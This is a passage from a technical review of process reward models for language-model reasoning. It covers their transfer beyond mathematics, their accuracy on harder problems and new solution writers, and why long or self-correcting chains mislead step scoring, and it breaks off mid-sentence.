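Mathematics PRMs might do badly in law because the underlying model has learned too little law. Suppose a customer orders rolls from a baker by telephone and then refuses to pay. One step of a solution reads, "The agreement was never in writing, so it cannot be binding." This is wrong in most legal systems, which generally enforce ordinary oral contracts. But the step is fluent, fits the facts and involves no calculation, so a PRM can detect the error only if it has learned that rule.

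A different problem arises when the PRM has the knowledge but hasn't learned to assess the type of argument. A later step might be: "The baker accepted late payment twice before, so a court would probably excuse the delay." This doesn't follow with certainty from the earlier steps, so a PRM trained on derivations might treat it as a gap. *ContextPRM* favors a similar explanation, citing the different styles of reasoning in the sciences and humanities.

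The difference in question format might also hurt transfer. MMLU-Pro questions offer up to ten options and solutions end by naming a letter, while PRM800K's problems have no options. An MMLU-Pro solution can reach the right letter by eliminating the others or by guessing, neither of which is common in PRM800K.

Format alone can't explain the difference between subjects, because MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions are multiple-choice too. The Qwen PRM gained 4.80 points on those and 0.35 in law, with the same solution writer. The experiment with equal-sized training sets supports this, since the mathematics-only version had as much training on the format as the mixed one and still did worse. Chen and colleagues' results also show that a PRM can handle a large change of format, from mathematical solutions to programs.

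The multiple-choice format could still matter more in some subjects than in others. In mathematics, a policy can often calculate the answer and then find the matching letter, whereas in law it may have to compare the options one by one. Training on multiple-choice mathematics wouldn't prepare a PRM to judge such comparisons, but that difficulty comes as much from the form of the argument as from the format of the question.

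Some evidence suggests that missing knowledge limits how well mathematics-trained PRMs transfer to other subjects. LlamaPRM800K and the Qwen PRM were both trained on PRM800K, but LlamaPRM800K, which starts from a general model, gained more in the nine subjects furthest from mathematics (0.86 against 0.40 points) and less in mathematics (3.00 against 4.80). However, the difference in those nine subjects amounts to only about six questions, and LlamaPRM800K was again scoring text written by the model it was trained from. The good results on code also fit this explanation, since a general 72-billion-parameter model has probably learned a lot about programming before any PRM training.

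The gains from training on other subjects suggest that lack of knowledge isn't the main obstacle, at least in law. LlamaPRM800K and VersaPRM both started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and were trained on PRM800K, but LlamaPRM800K gained 0.97 points in law and VersaPRM gained 7.93. VersaPRM's additional training data included only 500 law questions, which seems too few to teach a model much law. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct therefore probably had relevant knowledge that training on PRM800K hadn't taught it to apply when scoring steps. But VersaPRM could have learned some law from the additional data, because exam questions often test the same legal doctrines and the labels came from a larger model that had seen the right answers.

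The comparisons using equal-sized training sets and different starting models can't separate the effect of missing knowledge from that of unfamiliar arguments. A random sample from 14 subjects adds both facts and forms of argument, and two starting models differ in both their training text and their knowledge. The decline in gains from physics to law can't separate the two effects either, because law is further from mathematics than physics is in both its facts and its arguments.

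Putting the relevant facts in the PRM's prompt would help show whether it scores poorly because it lacks knowledge or because of the form of the argument. If a mathematics PRM began to score legal reasoning accurately once it could read the applicable rules, it had lacked knowledge, but if its scores stayed inaccurate, the form of the argument would be the more likely cause.

Another way would be to test which kinds of error a mathematics PRM misses. Zeng and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite correct steps to introduce specified types of error, including false facts, contradictions of earlier steps and irrelevant statements, which yielded 73,829 flawed steps. They used these only as extra training data, where the benefit was not significant, but after a quality check the steps could also serve as a test set. If the PRM's problem is a lack of knowledge, it should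 catch contradictions in a legal argument but miss false statements of law. The test could show whether it does this or misses both.

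## Harder problems and stronger solution writers

PRMs can also lose accuracy within mathematics, when the problems are harder than those in the training data or when a stronger model writes the solutions. Several early open PRMs lost at least half of their ProcessBench score between grade-school problems and the hardest olympiad-level set, though some newer ones lose almost nothing. The harder sets also contain longer solutions written by stronger models, so problem difficulty may not explain the whole drop.

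### How ProcessBench measures error detection

Zheng and colleagues had twelve open Qwen and Llama models write the solutions in ProcessBench. Some models break lines after every equation and others write long paragraphs, so the researchers used another model to divide all the solutions into comparable steps. They then chose 200 solutions with right final answers and 200 with wrong ones for GSM8K, and 500 of each for the other three sets.

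Three experts looked for the first wrong step in each solution, using the reference solution. If they disagreed, up to two more experts joined until three gave the same answer. About 30% of the solutions were discarded during annotation, mostly because the experts couldn't agree. Among the solutions that remained, the first three experts agreed on 95.9% of the flawless GSM8K solutions but only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH ones. The labels are therefore less certain on hard problems. The hard sets may also be easier than a random sample of solutions, because the most disputed cases are missing.

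F1 is the harmonic mean of a PRM's scores on flawed and flawless solutions, so a low score on either lowers it sharply. A PRM that scores 20% on flawed solutions and 90% on flawless ones gets 2 × 0.20 × 0.90 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.33, or 33%. The ordinary average, 55%, would overstate the performance of a PRM that misses four errors in five. Flagging step 3 when the error is in step 2 counts as a miss.

### Scores at four levels of difficulty

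The table shows F1 for selected models. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-PRM on filtered rollout labels and released it in two sizes. TCRM, from *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), was trained on outcome labels only. GenPRM and GPRM are generative verifiers, and o1-mini is an OpenAI reasoning model that Zheng and colleagues prompted to look for errors.

| Model | Average | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
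|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd's PRM, 7B | 31.5 | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| TCRM, 8B | 44.9 | 68.9 | 47.7 | 34.8 | 28.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 |
| GenPRM-7B | 74.3 | 73.7 | 77.9 | 71.8 | 73.8 |
| GPRM-14B | 75.8 | 74.7 | 79.3 | 73.9 | 75.3 |
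| o1-mini, prompted | 87.9 | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

Math-Shepherd's PRM loses half its F1 score from GSM8K to Omni-MATH, and Skywork's loses 70%. A badly chosen threshold explains little of this drop. Zheng and colleagues set the threshold for Skywork's PRM on GSM8K. When they instead chose the best threshold for each set, its F1 rose only from 22.9 to 27.1 on OlympiadBench and from 21.0 to 23.1 on Omni-MATH.

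The best newer PRMs score nearly as well on hard problems as on easy ones on this benchmark. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's score drops by about a fifth from GSM8K to Omni-MATH, and GenPRM and GPRM score about the same on both. But GenPRM and GPRM's scores are even partly because these models are weak on easy problems. GPRM-14B finds the first error in 72.5% of flawed Omni-MATH solutions but only 62.3% of flawed GSM8K ones, whereas Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B finds it in 72.0% of the flawed GSM8K solutions.

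*GPRM* describes a model that reads the whole solution, including later steps, before judging a step. This gives it information that an ordinary PRM lacks, but a search procedure has to complete an unfinished solution before GPRM can score the latest step. GenPRM has nearly the same flat profile without reading ahead, so later steps can't be essential to a flat profile. Writing out a check isn't enough to produce one, since QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, writes long checks of each solution and its F1 still fell from 88.0 on GSM8K to 61.3 on Omni-MATH.

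No 2026 PRM in these comparisons has a higher average than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which GPRM's comparison leaves out. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM is the strongest overall of the models it compares, although the paper's new method beats it by 4.2% on MATH. TCRM shows that the old steep decline persists, at least for reward models trained without step labels. The 2024 model o1-mini is still well ahead of every PRM in the table.

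### What else changes along with difficulty

Harder problems need more steps, and every extra step is another chance for a false alarm. Flawless solutions have 5.1 steps on average in GSM8K and 8.7 in OlympiadBench. The 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels accepted 95.3% of the flawless GSM8K solutions. If its chance of wrongly flagging a step stayed the same, it would accept about

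0.953^(8.7 ÷ 5.1) ≈ 0.92,

or 92%, of those in OlympiadBench. It actually accepted 87.3%, so length can explain roughly three of the eight points it lost. For the PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on their new rollout labels, the same calculation predicts a fall from 91.2% to about 85%, far above the 41.3% it actually accepted. That PRM must have judged individual steps much more harshly on the harder problems.

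Length matters less for flawed solutions, because many first errors occur within the first few steps, even on olympiad problems. Yet the PRM trained on human labels found 53.1% of the errors in GSM8K solutions but only 35.7% of those in OlympiadBench solutions.

Flawed solutions that still reach the right answer explain little of this decline. They make up 259 of the 759 flawed Omni-MATH solutions but only 7 of the 207 flawed GSM8K ones, and their errors might be harder to notice because the answer is intact. When they are removed, the human-label PRM's accuracy on the remaining flawed solutions, calculated from the detection rates that Zhang and colleagues report, is about 37% on OlympiadBench and 31% on Omni-MATH, each little more than a point higher than before. Errors that lead to wrong answers must therefore also be harder to find in the olympiad-level sets.

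The solution writers also change. Zheng and colleagues left out the less accurate models when they collected annotations for the two hardest sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Four models that together wrote about a third of the GSM8K and MATH solutions contributed none to either. A drop in performance between MATH and OlympiadBench therefore combines the effects of harder problems and stronger writers. ProcessBench records which model wrote each solution, so researchers could partly separate the two effects by comparing results on the same writers' solutions across all four sets.

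*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) varied problem difficulty and writer strength independently, though for a different kind of verifier. The researchers prompted 14 open models and GPT-4o to write a check of a solution and then accept or reject it as a whole. The same 15 models also wrote the solutions, each writing 64 per problem for about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. To separate difficulty from writer strength, the researchers measured a problem's difficulty by its average success rate across all the writers. Where possible, each verifier judged four right and four wrong solutions by each writer to each problem.

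As problems got harder, verifiers accepted fewer of the correct solutions, but they did not get consistently better or worse at rejecting wrong ones. When a stronger model had written the solutions, verifiers rejected far fewer of the wrong ones and accepted slightly more of the correct ones.

Zhou and colleagues counted a solution as right whenever its final answer was right. In ProcessBench, however, experts found errors in more than half of the Omni-MATH solutions with right final answers. A verifier that rejected one of these solutions for its faulty reasoning would have been marked wrong, so some of the apparent decline on hard problems may come from verifiers correctly rejecting flawed solutions. This problem affects the result about stronger writers less, because a wrong answer nearly always follows from a wrong step.

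If the same pattern holds for PRMs, the poor error detection on ProcessBench's harder sets is due more to stronger solution writers than to harder mathematics. The human-label PRM fits this reading, since its score fell 23 points from GSM8K to Omni-MATH on flawed solutions but only 9 on flawless ones. However, finding the exact step that went wrong is harder than rejecting a wrong answer, and problem difficulty may affect the two tasks differently.

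A PRM may also struggle because its underlying model couldn't solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues found that models better at solving problems were generally better at verifying solutions, but the relationship varied with difficulty. Solving ability made little difference on easy problems, steadily improved verification on medium ones, and had a threshold effect on hard ones. When the solution writer was strong, or the problems were very easy or very hard, replacing a 7-billion-parameter Qwen verifier with GPT-4o brought no additional benefit.

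A model that can solve a problem may still miss errors in someone else's solution. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct answers 96.7% of GSM8K problems correctly by majority vote over eight solutions. When Zheng and colleagues prompted it to check solutions, it found only 15.5% of the errors in the GSM8K set. After training on PRM800K, which contains step labels on MATH problems, the same model found 53.1%. Much of its initial failure therefore came from a lack of skill at checking, which it could learn from those labels.

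### New solution writers on the same problems

Hanning Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, kept the problem sets fixed and changed the model that wrote the solutions. They trained 8-billion-parameter PRMs on one model's solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems, then used them to select among another model's solutions. A Mistral 7B model wrote one set of training solutions, and DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct wrote the other. Each set contained about 260,000 solutions, and the model that wrote them also generated the 16 rollouts used to label each step.

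Their labels are a compromise between the soft and hard labels described earlier. If a share p of the rollouts succeeds, the label is

(1/η) ln[(1 − p) + p e^η],

where the setting η controls how optimistic the label is. This formula comes from a version of reinforcement learning that penalizes a policy for moving away from its starting point. As η approaches 0, the label becomes the soft label p, and as η grows, it approaches the hard label. The baker's prefix with p = 0.75 gets 0.88 at η = 2, the setting for the Mistral data, and 0.97 at η = 10, the setting for the DeepSeek data.

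The next table gives the accuracy of a single solution and of best-of-N selection, where each solution's score is its lowest step score.

| Writer of the training solutions | Writer of the test solutions | Test set | One solution, % | Best-of-4, % | Best-of-64, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mistral | GSM8K | 78.1 | 86.0 | 89.5 |
| Mistral | DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | GSM8K | 88.2 | 89.5 | 90.7 |
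| Mistral | Mistral | 500 MATH problems | 29.4 | 34.8 | 41.3 |
| Mistral | DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 500 MATH problems | 51.0 | 52.6 | 57.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 500 MATH problems | 42.8 | 50.8 | 53.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B | 500 MATH problems | 66.2 | 69.1 | 70.4 |

PRMs still helped when a stronger model wrote the solutions, but they helped less. On MATH, best-of-64 gained 11.9 and 10.7 points over a single solution when the same model wrote the solutions as in training, and 6.0 and 4.2 points when a stronger model wrote them. Hanning Zhang and colleagues suggest that the rollout labels explain the smaller gains, because they mark a step as bad if the weaker model can't reach the correct answer from it.

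Stronger policies also make fewer mistakes for a PRM to remove, which accounts for some of the difference. As a share of the single-solution error rate, the gains on MATH were 17% and 19% with familiar writers and 12% with each of the stronger ones. By this measure, the loss from changing the writer looks closer to a third than to a half. The comparison still isn't quite fair, because the stronger policies' remaining errors may be concentrated on problems for which none of the 64 solutions is right. Training another PRM on solutions by DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL and testing it on that policy would show how much of the gap comes from the unfamiliar writer.

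The paper also reports "reward hacking", its term for accuracy that stalls or falls as N grows. On solutions from OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B, the PRM trained on the new labels stayed at about 70.4% from best-of-8 onward, while the one trained on ordinary soft labels fell from 69.3% at best-of-16 to 68.3% at best-of-64. That one-point drop is five problems, and repeated runs varied by 0.5 to 0.8 points, so the evidence is stronger for the stall than for the fall.

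Accuracy can also stop rising when a PRM scores solutions from the same writer it was trained on. Hanning Zhang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter PRM on Mistral solutions and tested it on the same policy. Its accuracy on MATH was 37.0% with 16 solutions and 36.3% with 64, a smaller drop than the roughly two points mentioned in the paper's text. The 3- and 8-billion-parameter versions kept improving up to 64 solutions, so a PRM's size can matter as well as whether it was trained on the writer's solutions.

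An ORM trained on the same Mistral data generalized worse to solutions by a different model, DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL. On MATH, its accuracy fell from 55.2% for best-of-16 to 53.4% for best-of-64. On GSM8K, its best-of-64 accuracy was no better than that of a single solution.

### Learning from easier problems

A PRM can lose accuracy on harder problems and still be useful there. Zhiqing Sun, Yu and colleagues made an early case for this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024). They found that reward models trained on the easier levels of MATH could help choose among solutions to the harder levels. Their argument matters most for problems too hard for people to label reliably.

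Sun and colleagues later built Epic50k, a set of 50,000 labeled steps from 3,500 MATH problems, with more than half from the two hardest of MATH's five levels. They trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on three datasets and tested each PRM on ProcessBench. Skywork-PRM-1.5B, which starts from a newer Qwen model, is an outside comparison.

| Training data or model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
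|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic50k | 55.6 | 36.1 | 20.2 | 30.0 |
| Math-Shepherd | 48.9 | 34.1 | 9.8 | 13.7 |
| PRM800K | 34.0 | 55.3 | 34.2 | 41.0 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 59.0 | 48.0 | 19.3 | 19.2 |

Sun and colleagues present the Epic50k model's lead over Skywork's PRM on the two hardest sets as strong generalization from easier to harder problems. The lead is 10.8 points on Omni-MATH but only 0.9 on OlympiadBench, and the Epic50k model still scores far lower on both sets than on GSM8K. The comparison with the Math-Shepherd model is more informative because both start from the same base model. The Epic50k model's F1 is roughly double the Math-Shepherd model's on olympiad-level problems, but just two points higher on MATH.

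Better labels probably contributed to this, but overlap between the models that wrote the training and test solutions may have helped too. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct wrote many of the solutions in Epic50k, and they also wrote 27% of the solutions in ProcessBench's OlympiadBench set and 29% of those in its Omni-MATH set. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM has a similar advantage because its training data includes solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct models, which wrote about a quarter of the solutions in each of these two sets.

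PRM800K provides a cleaner test because its solutions came from a model based on GPT-4 that wrote none of ProcessBench's solutions. Zheng and colleagues also removed any training problems that appear in ProcessBench. The 7-billion-parameter PRM they trained on this data kept about 80% of its MATH score on OlympiadBench and 70% on Omni-MATH. Much of what it learned therefore carried over to problems that were harder and solutions that came from new writers. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* also reports training on PRM800K's solutions, but without the human labels. Its method scored 8 F1 points higher on GSM8K and 14 points higher on OlympiadBench than a language model prompted as a judge.

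The 1.5-billion-parameter PRM trained on PRM800K scored higher on Omni-MATH (41.0) than on GSM8K (34.0). GSM8K's grade-school problems are easier, but they are word problems about everyday quantities, unlike competition problems, and PRM800K contains no grade-school problems. A small PRM may therefore transfer better to harder problems that resemble its training data than to easier ones that don't.

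Better error detection on hard problems also seems to help with choosing answers, though the relationship is loose. On OlympiadBench, majority voting over eight solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct reached 44.4%. Choosing among them with the 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on PRM800K reached 44.0%, and choosing with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B reached 47.6%. At least one of the eight solutions was right for 59.6% of the problems, so Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B achieved about a fifth of the possible improvement over voting. It achieved a similar share on MATH, where its error-detection F1 is 10 points higher than on OlympiadBench.

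A 72-billion-parameter ORM scored higher on OlympiadBench than the PRM of the same size, 49.9% to 48.1%. But when Zhang and colleagues used this ORM to locate errors by scoring each step separately, its F1 on OlympiadBench was 37.6, about half the PRM's 74.3.

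## Why longer chains and corrected mistakes mislead step-by-step scoring

A PRM that sometimes flags a sound step rejects more sound chains as chains get longer. It also tends to reject a chain that contains a mistake and later corrects it. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, first released in October 2025, Dong Bok Lee, Seanie Lee and colleagues attribute the disappointing results of PRMs outside mathematics to these two problems and to noisy step labels. Their evidence is fairly good for PRMs that write out their checks and weaker for ordinary PRMs.

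### Four reward models under one protocol

Lee and colleagues compared discriminative and generative versions of an ORM and a PRM. The discriminative versions output scores directly, and the PRM's lowest step score becomes the solution's score. The generative versions write a check first. The generative ORM checks the whole solution and ends with "Yes" or "No". The generative PRM marks each step correct or incorrect, stops at the first incorrect one and then gives an overall verdict. For both generative versions, they sampled 10 or 16 checks per solution and averaged the probability of "Yes".

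In mathematics, they trained all four reward models on PRM800K, starting from models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Each reward model then chose among 16 solutions that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had written for each GSM8K and MATH problem. The discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM, as in Lightman and colleagues' earlier work. Both generative models beat the discriminative ones, with the generative ORM slightly ahead. The smaller discriminative ORM did worse than majority voting.

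For other subjects, the training data was VersaPRM's data from MMLU-Pro, and the starting model had 14 billion parameters. The table gives best-of-16 accuracy (%) across MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects for solutions by five models. The bottom row is the unweighted average of the rows above it.

| Solution writer | One solution | Majority voting | ORM | PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
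| SmolLM3-3B | 40.4 | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57.0 | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 50.3 | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.4 | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 65.9 | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 |
| Average | 53.2 | 59.1 | 65.6 | 65.4 | 69.2 | 65.5 |

The generative ORM did best with every solution writer, and the discriminative PRM no longer had the lead over the discriminative ORM that it had in mathematics. Lee and colleagues overstate the generative PRM's weakness when they call it "not competitive". With four solutions per question, it was on average more than a point behind the discriminative PRM. With 16, it had caught up, and it beat both discriminative models on solutions by Gemma and the larger Llama. It clearly trailed only the generative ORM, by 3.7 points.

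Part of the difference between mathematics and the other subjects may come from the labels. In mathematics, Lee and colleagues trained the ORMs to accept a solution only if every step was correct. On MMLU-Pro, they trained them on whether the final answer was right, which is what best-of-N measures. The step labels for MMLU-Pro were probably also worse, because a language model supplied them instead of human annotators. The PRM might therefore have lost its lead even if the subject had stayed the same.

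The generative ORM also had some advantages unrelated to how it scores a chain. It learned from checks written by QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, and it took more than 100 times as long per solution as a discriminative model. The generative PRM also learned from QwQ-32B's checks, but it had only 94,156 training examples, while the generative ORM had 171,780.

Lee and colleagues then tested their MMLU-Pro reward models on three other benchmarks without further training. On GPQA-Diamond, the generative ORM did best. On MedQA (medical exam questions) and LEXam (law exam questions), both generative models clearly beat both discriminative ones. The generative ORM beat the generative PRM on solutions by SmolLM3-3B, and the two were about equal on solutions by Gemma. The medicine and law results cover only solutions by these two fairly small models, because the researchers left out the other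 three solution writers, whose accuracy was poor even compared with random guessing.

The generative models also depended less on varied training data. When Lee and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each MMLU-Pro subject, accuracy fell a lot for the discriminative models. For the generative models, it fell only a little, and in some subjects it rose.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose a PRM wrongly scores a sound step below 0.5 in 5% of cases, independently at each step. If a chain's score is its lowest step score, the PRM rejects a sound chain of T steps with probability

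1 − 0.95ᵀ,

which is 23% for 5 steps and 64% for 20.

The result depends heavily on the false alarms being independent. Suppose instead that they all fall on 10% of the sound chains, perhaps those in an unfamiliar style, and that the PRM has a 50% chance of flagging each step in these chains. The average false-alarm rate is still 5% per step, but the PRM rejects 9.7% of sound chains at 5 steps and 10.0% at 20.

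Best-of-N is also less affected by false alarms than a fixed threshold is. If 8 of 16 solutions are sound 20-step chains and each has a 64% chance of a false alarm, the chance that all eight get one is only 0.64⁸ ≈ 0.03, so at least one sound chain will nearly always keep a high score. False alarms do more harm when sound chains are rare or longer than the wrong ones.

The MMLU-Pro results fit this distinction. Lee and colleagues sorted chains into eight groups by length, from one or two steps up to 14 or more. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, both PRMs became considerably worse than the ORMs at judging final answers as chains got longer. In best-of-N, only the generative PRM shows a clear effect of chain length. Across subjects, the correlation between average chain length and the gain over majority voting was −0.608 for the generative PRM, −0.058 for the discriminative PRM, +0.316 for the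 discriminative ORM and +0.399 for the generative ORM. With 14 subjects, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.53 to differ from zero at the 5% significance level.

The aggregation results also suggest that false alarms weren't the discriminative PRM's main problem. Averaging the step scores did worse than taking their minimum for all five solution writers, by 0.3 to 2.5 points in best-of-16. If false alarms were the main problem, averaging should have done better, because it makes a single false alarm matter less. But it also makes a real error matter less, so this test isn't decisive.

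### What the theorems assume

Lee and colleagues also offer proofs that a PRM's error grows with the length of the chain while an ORM's stays within a fixed limit. They take the logarithms of the predicted and true probabilities that a chain is correct and measure error as the squared difference between them. For a discriminative PRM whose step scores are multiplied together, the expected error is at least

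(σ² − 2kρ) × T.

σ² is a lower limit on the average variance of the per-step errors in the chain. Errors more than k steps apart must be uncorrelated. Errors closer together may partly cancel, but their covariance can't be lower than −ρ. The bound is useful only if σ² is larger than 2kρ.

The proof adds up the step errors. The variance of their sum is the sum of their variances, which is at least σ²T, plus twice the covariance of each pair. At most kT pairs are close enough to be correlated, so cancellation can remove no more than 2kρT, and the variance is at least (σ² − 2kρ)T. With invented values of σ² = 0.01, k = 1 and ρ = 0.002, this bound is 0.03 for 5 steps and 0.12 for 20. Taking the square root and undoing the logarithm shows that the chain's score would typically be off by a factor of at least 1.19 for 5 steps and 1.41 for 20. For a generative PRM, randomness in the sampled checks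 adds to the variance and raises the bound.

Distant errors are probably correlated, because the same network scores every step and takes the whole prefix as input. For example, unusual notation in step 1 could lower the scores all the way to step 20. The bound still holds under this kind of correlation, because errors in the same direction add up faster. It can fail if distant errors cancel, which could happen if a PRM is about right on the chain as a whole but gives a low score to the wrong step, scoring step 3 too low and step 12 too high.

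Correlated errors have the opposite effect on how many sound chains a PRM rejects under the minimum rule. In the earlier example, concentrating the false alarms in a few chains made the rejection rate almost independent of chain length. The theorem therefore does not reliably predict rejection rates, and Lee and colleagues used the minimum in their main experiments.

The proof doesn't specify where the random error comes from. A trained discriminative PRM gives the same chain the same scores every time, so its error on that chain is fixed. The variance σ² could describe differences between PRMs from separate training runs. The first version of the paper required a minimum variance at every step. The revised version requires that minimum only on average, which allows for routine algebra steps with almost no error.

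The limit on the ORM's error is largely an assumption too. Lee and colleagues assume that its variance stays below a constant at every length and treat its average squared bias as another constant. But an ORM also has more text to judge in a longer chain, so its error could grow as well. The theorems show that multiplying step scores can make errors accumulate, but they don't show that ORMs avoid this problem.

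The proofs assume that a correct last step means every earlier step was correct. This excludes chains in which a mistake is later corrected, so the theorems don't apply to how PRMs handle such chains.

### Chains that recover from a mistake

Here is the recovery chain from the first section in numbered steps:

1. 12 × 15 = 170.
2. 170 − 100 = 70 rolls, which would need 8.75 bags.
3. That is uneven, so recheck: 12 × 15 = 180.
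4. 180 − 100 = 80 rolls, so she needs 10 bags.

A PRM can reject this chain for two reasons. The first is the minimum rule, under which a score of 0.1 on step 1 limits the whole chain to 0.1 at most, however good the other steps are. The second is that Lee and colleagues followed common practice and trained their discriminative PRM on each chain only up to its first wrong step. The training data therefore had no examples of a good step after a bad one, so the PRM could not learn from it that step 3 corrects the earlier mistake. Using the last step's score instead of the minimum solves only the first problem.

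To measure the effect, Lee and colleagues took the ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but end in the right answer. These are 15.3% of the benchmark, or about 520 of its 3,400 solutions, and half come from Omni-MATH. The PRMs did particularly poorly on them. Going from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters made the ORMs better and the PRMs worse. Lee and colleagues suggest that larger PRMs follow more closely the assumption that a chain can't recover from a mistake. A simpler possibility is that larger PRMs find more of the wrong steps.

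This test favors lenient models. Every chain in it has a right answer, so a model that accepted everything would score 100% by the usual definition of F1. The ORMs' training also makes their good results harder to interpret. In mathematics, Lee and colleagues trained them to reject any solution with a wrong step, so an ORM that accepts one of these chains is wrong according to its training labels. It may have detected the correction or missed the mistake.

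The ORMs could also have memorized the answers to well-known problems. To check, Lee and colleagues kept the last step of each chain and replaced the earlier steps with steps from other chains. Scores dropped sharply, and more so for larger models, so the ORMs weren't relying on the final answer alone. But this doesn't show that they follow corrections, since an ORM could reject the altered chains just because the steps don't fit together. A more direct test would remove only step 3 from a chain like the baker's and check whether the ORM's score falls.

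The 15.3% figure also overstates how common recovery is. Some of these solutions have only a gap in the argument, and others might have two mistakes that cancel, as in "12 × 15 = 170, and 170 − 100 = 80". On 500 MATH problems, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that reasoning and final answer very rarely disagreed. It used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to compare solutions with reference solutions, and the model may have missed flaws that ProcessBench's experts would catch. ProcessBench's olympiad-level problems probably also account for some of the difference.

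### Noisy labels and the loss of long chains

Step labels outside mathematics usually come from language models, which make mistakes. Lee and colleagues imitated such mistakes by randomly flipping some of PRM800K's human labels, varying both the share of affected solutions and the chance of a flip at each step. The discriminative PRM's performance on GSM8K fell sharply. One reason may be that training on a solution stops at the first step labeled wrong. If a correct step 2 in a 20-step chain is labeled wrong, the PRM learns from a false label and never trains on the 18 steps that follow.

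*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reports that a PRM trained on machine-made pseudo-labels had a very low F1 on ProcessBench. Real labeling errors aren't necessarily random. If a labeling model consistently misjudges one kind of legal argument, a PRM will learn that misjudgment, and adding more data with the same flaw won't correct it.

The generative PRM was more robust to the flipped labels. Lee and colleagues cite reports that random noise can make training more robust in mathematics. Their filtering might also explain the result. They trained on a written check only if its step verdicts matched the labels, and a competent model's verdict will usually differ from a flipped label. If they filtered after adding the noise, the filter would have removed most of the false labels.

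The same filter removes long chains more often, because they have more steps on which the checking model and the labels can disagree. If the two agree independently on each step 90% of the time, they agree on every step in 59% of 5-step chains but only 12% of 20-step chains. On MMLU-Pro, the generative PRM's filter kept 28.0% of the training chains, compared with 51.1% for the generative ORM, whose checks had to match only one label per chain. In engineering, the generative PRM's filter kept 13.5%.

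Lee and colleagues measured the resulting change in chain lengths with the Wasserstein distance. For two equally large sets of chains, this is the average difference in length after sorting each set by length and pairing the chains in order. The distance from the test chains was 0.2 steps for the unfiltered training data, 0.5 for the generative ORM's data and 3.1 for the generative PRM's. In engineering, the distance for the generative PRM's data was 12.7. With PRM800K, filtering instead brought the lengths closer to those in the test set, which may be one reason the generative PRM did better in mathematics.

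Subjects with a larger length shift gained less from the generative PRM. The correlation between the shift and the gain over majority voting was −0.625, compared with 0.05 to 0.35 for the other three models. The filter removes the most chains where chains are long, so this correlation doesn't separate the length shift from length itself. The gain's correlation with average length was similar, at −0.608, and both correlations may well reflect the same pattern.

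Two attempted fixes suggest that the length shift isn't the whole explanation:

| Generative PRM's training data | Chains kept, % | Distance from test lengths, steps | Best-of-16, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.0 | 3.08 | 64.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash relabels about 60% of steps | 44.0 | 3.27 | 64.8 |
| Filter requires less exact agreement | 45.5 | 2.00 | 64.8 |

The looser filter accepted a check of a wrong solution as long as the labels marked some step as wrong, even if the check flagged a different step. It cut the distance by a third, but accuracy rose by only 0.6 points and stayed more than five points below the generative ORM's 70.0%. The remaining distance is about four times the generative ORM's, so reducing it further might raise accuracy more. The new labels raised the discriminative PRM's accuracy from 65.6% to 66.6%. Label noise probably lowered its accuracy somewhat, but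 replacing the labels still left it well below the generative ORM.

### When rejecting a flawed chain is the right answer

All these tests, like Zhang and colleagues' best-of-8 comparison, are scored on the final answer, so a PRM loses points for rejecting flawed reasoning that ends in the right answer. A PRM meant to check that every step is sound should reject such reasoning.

Some researchers build this standard into their definitions. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines a prefix as wrong once it contains a logical error, and counts every continuation of that prefix as wrong too. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) presents its reward model's tendency to drop scores at the first error and keep them low as a strength, and criticizes Li and Li's Process Q-value Model for sometimes giving high scores after a fatal error.

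This defense works for canceling mistakes but less well for genuine recoveries. In the recovery chain above, steps 3 and 4 don't rely on the wrong product, and together they form a complete argument for the right answer. A teacher might deduct nothing. Whether a PRM should accept the chain depends on the target:

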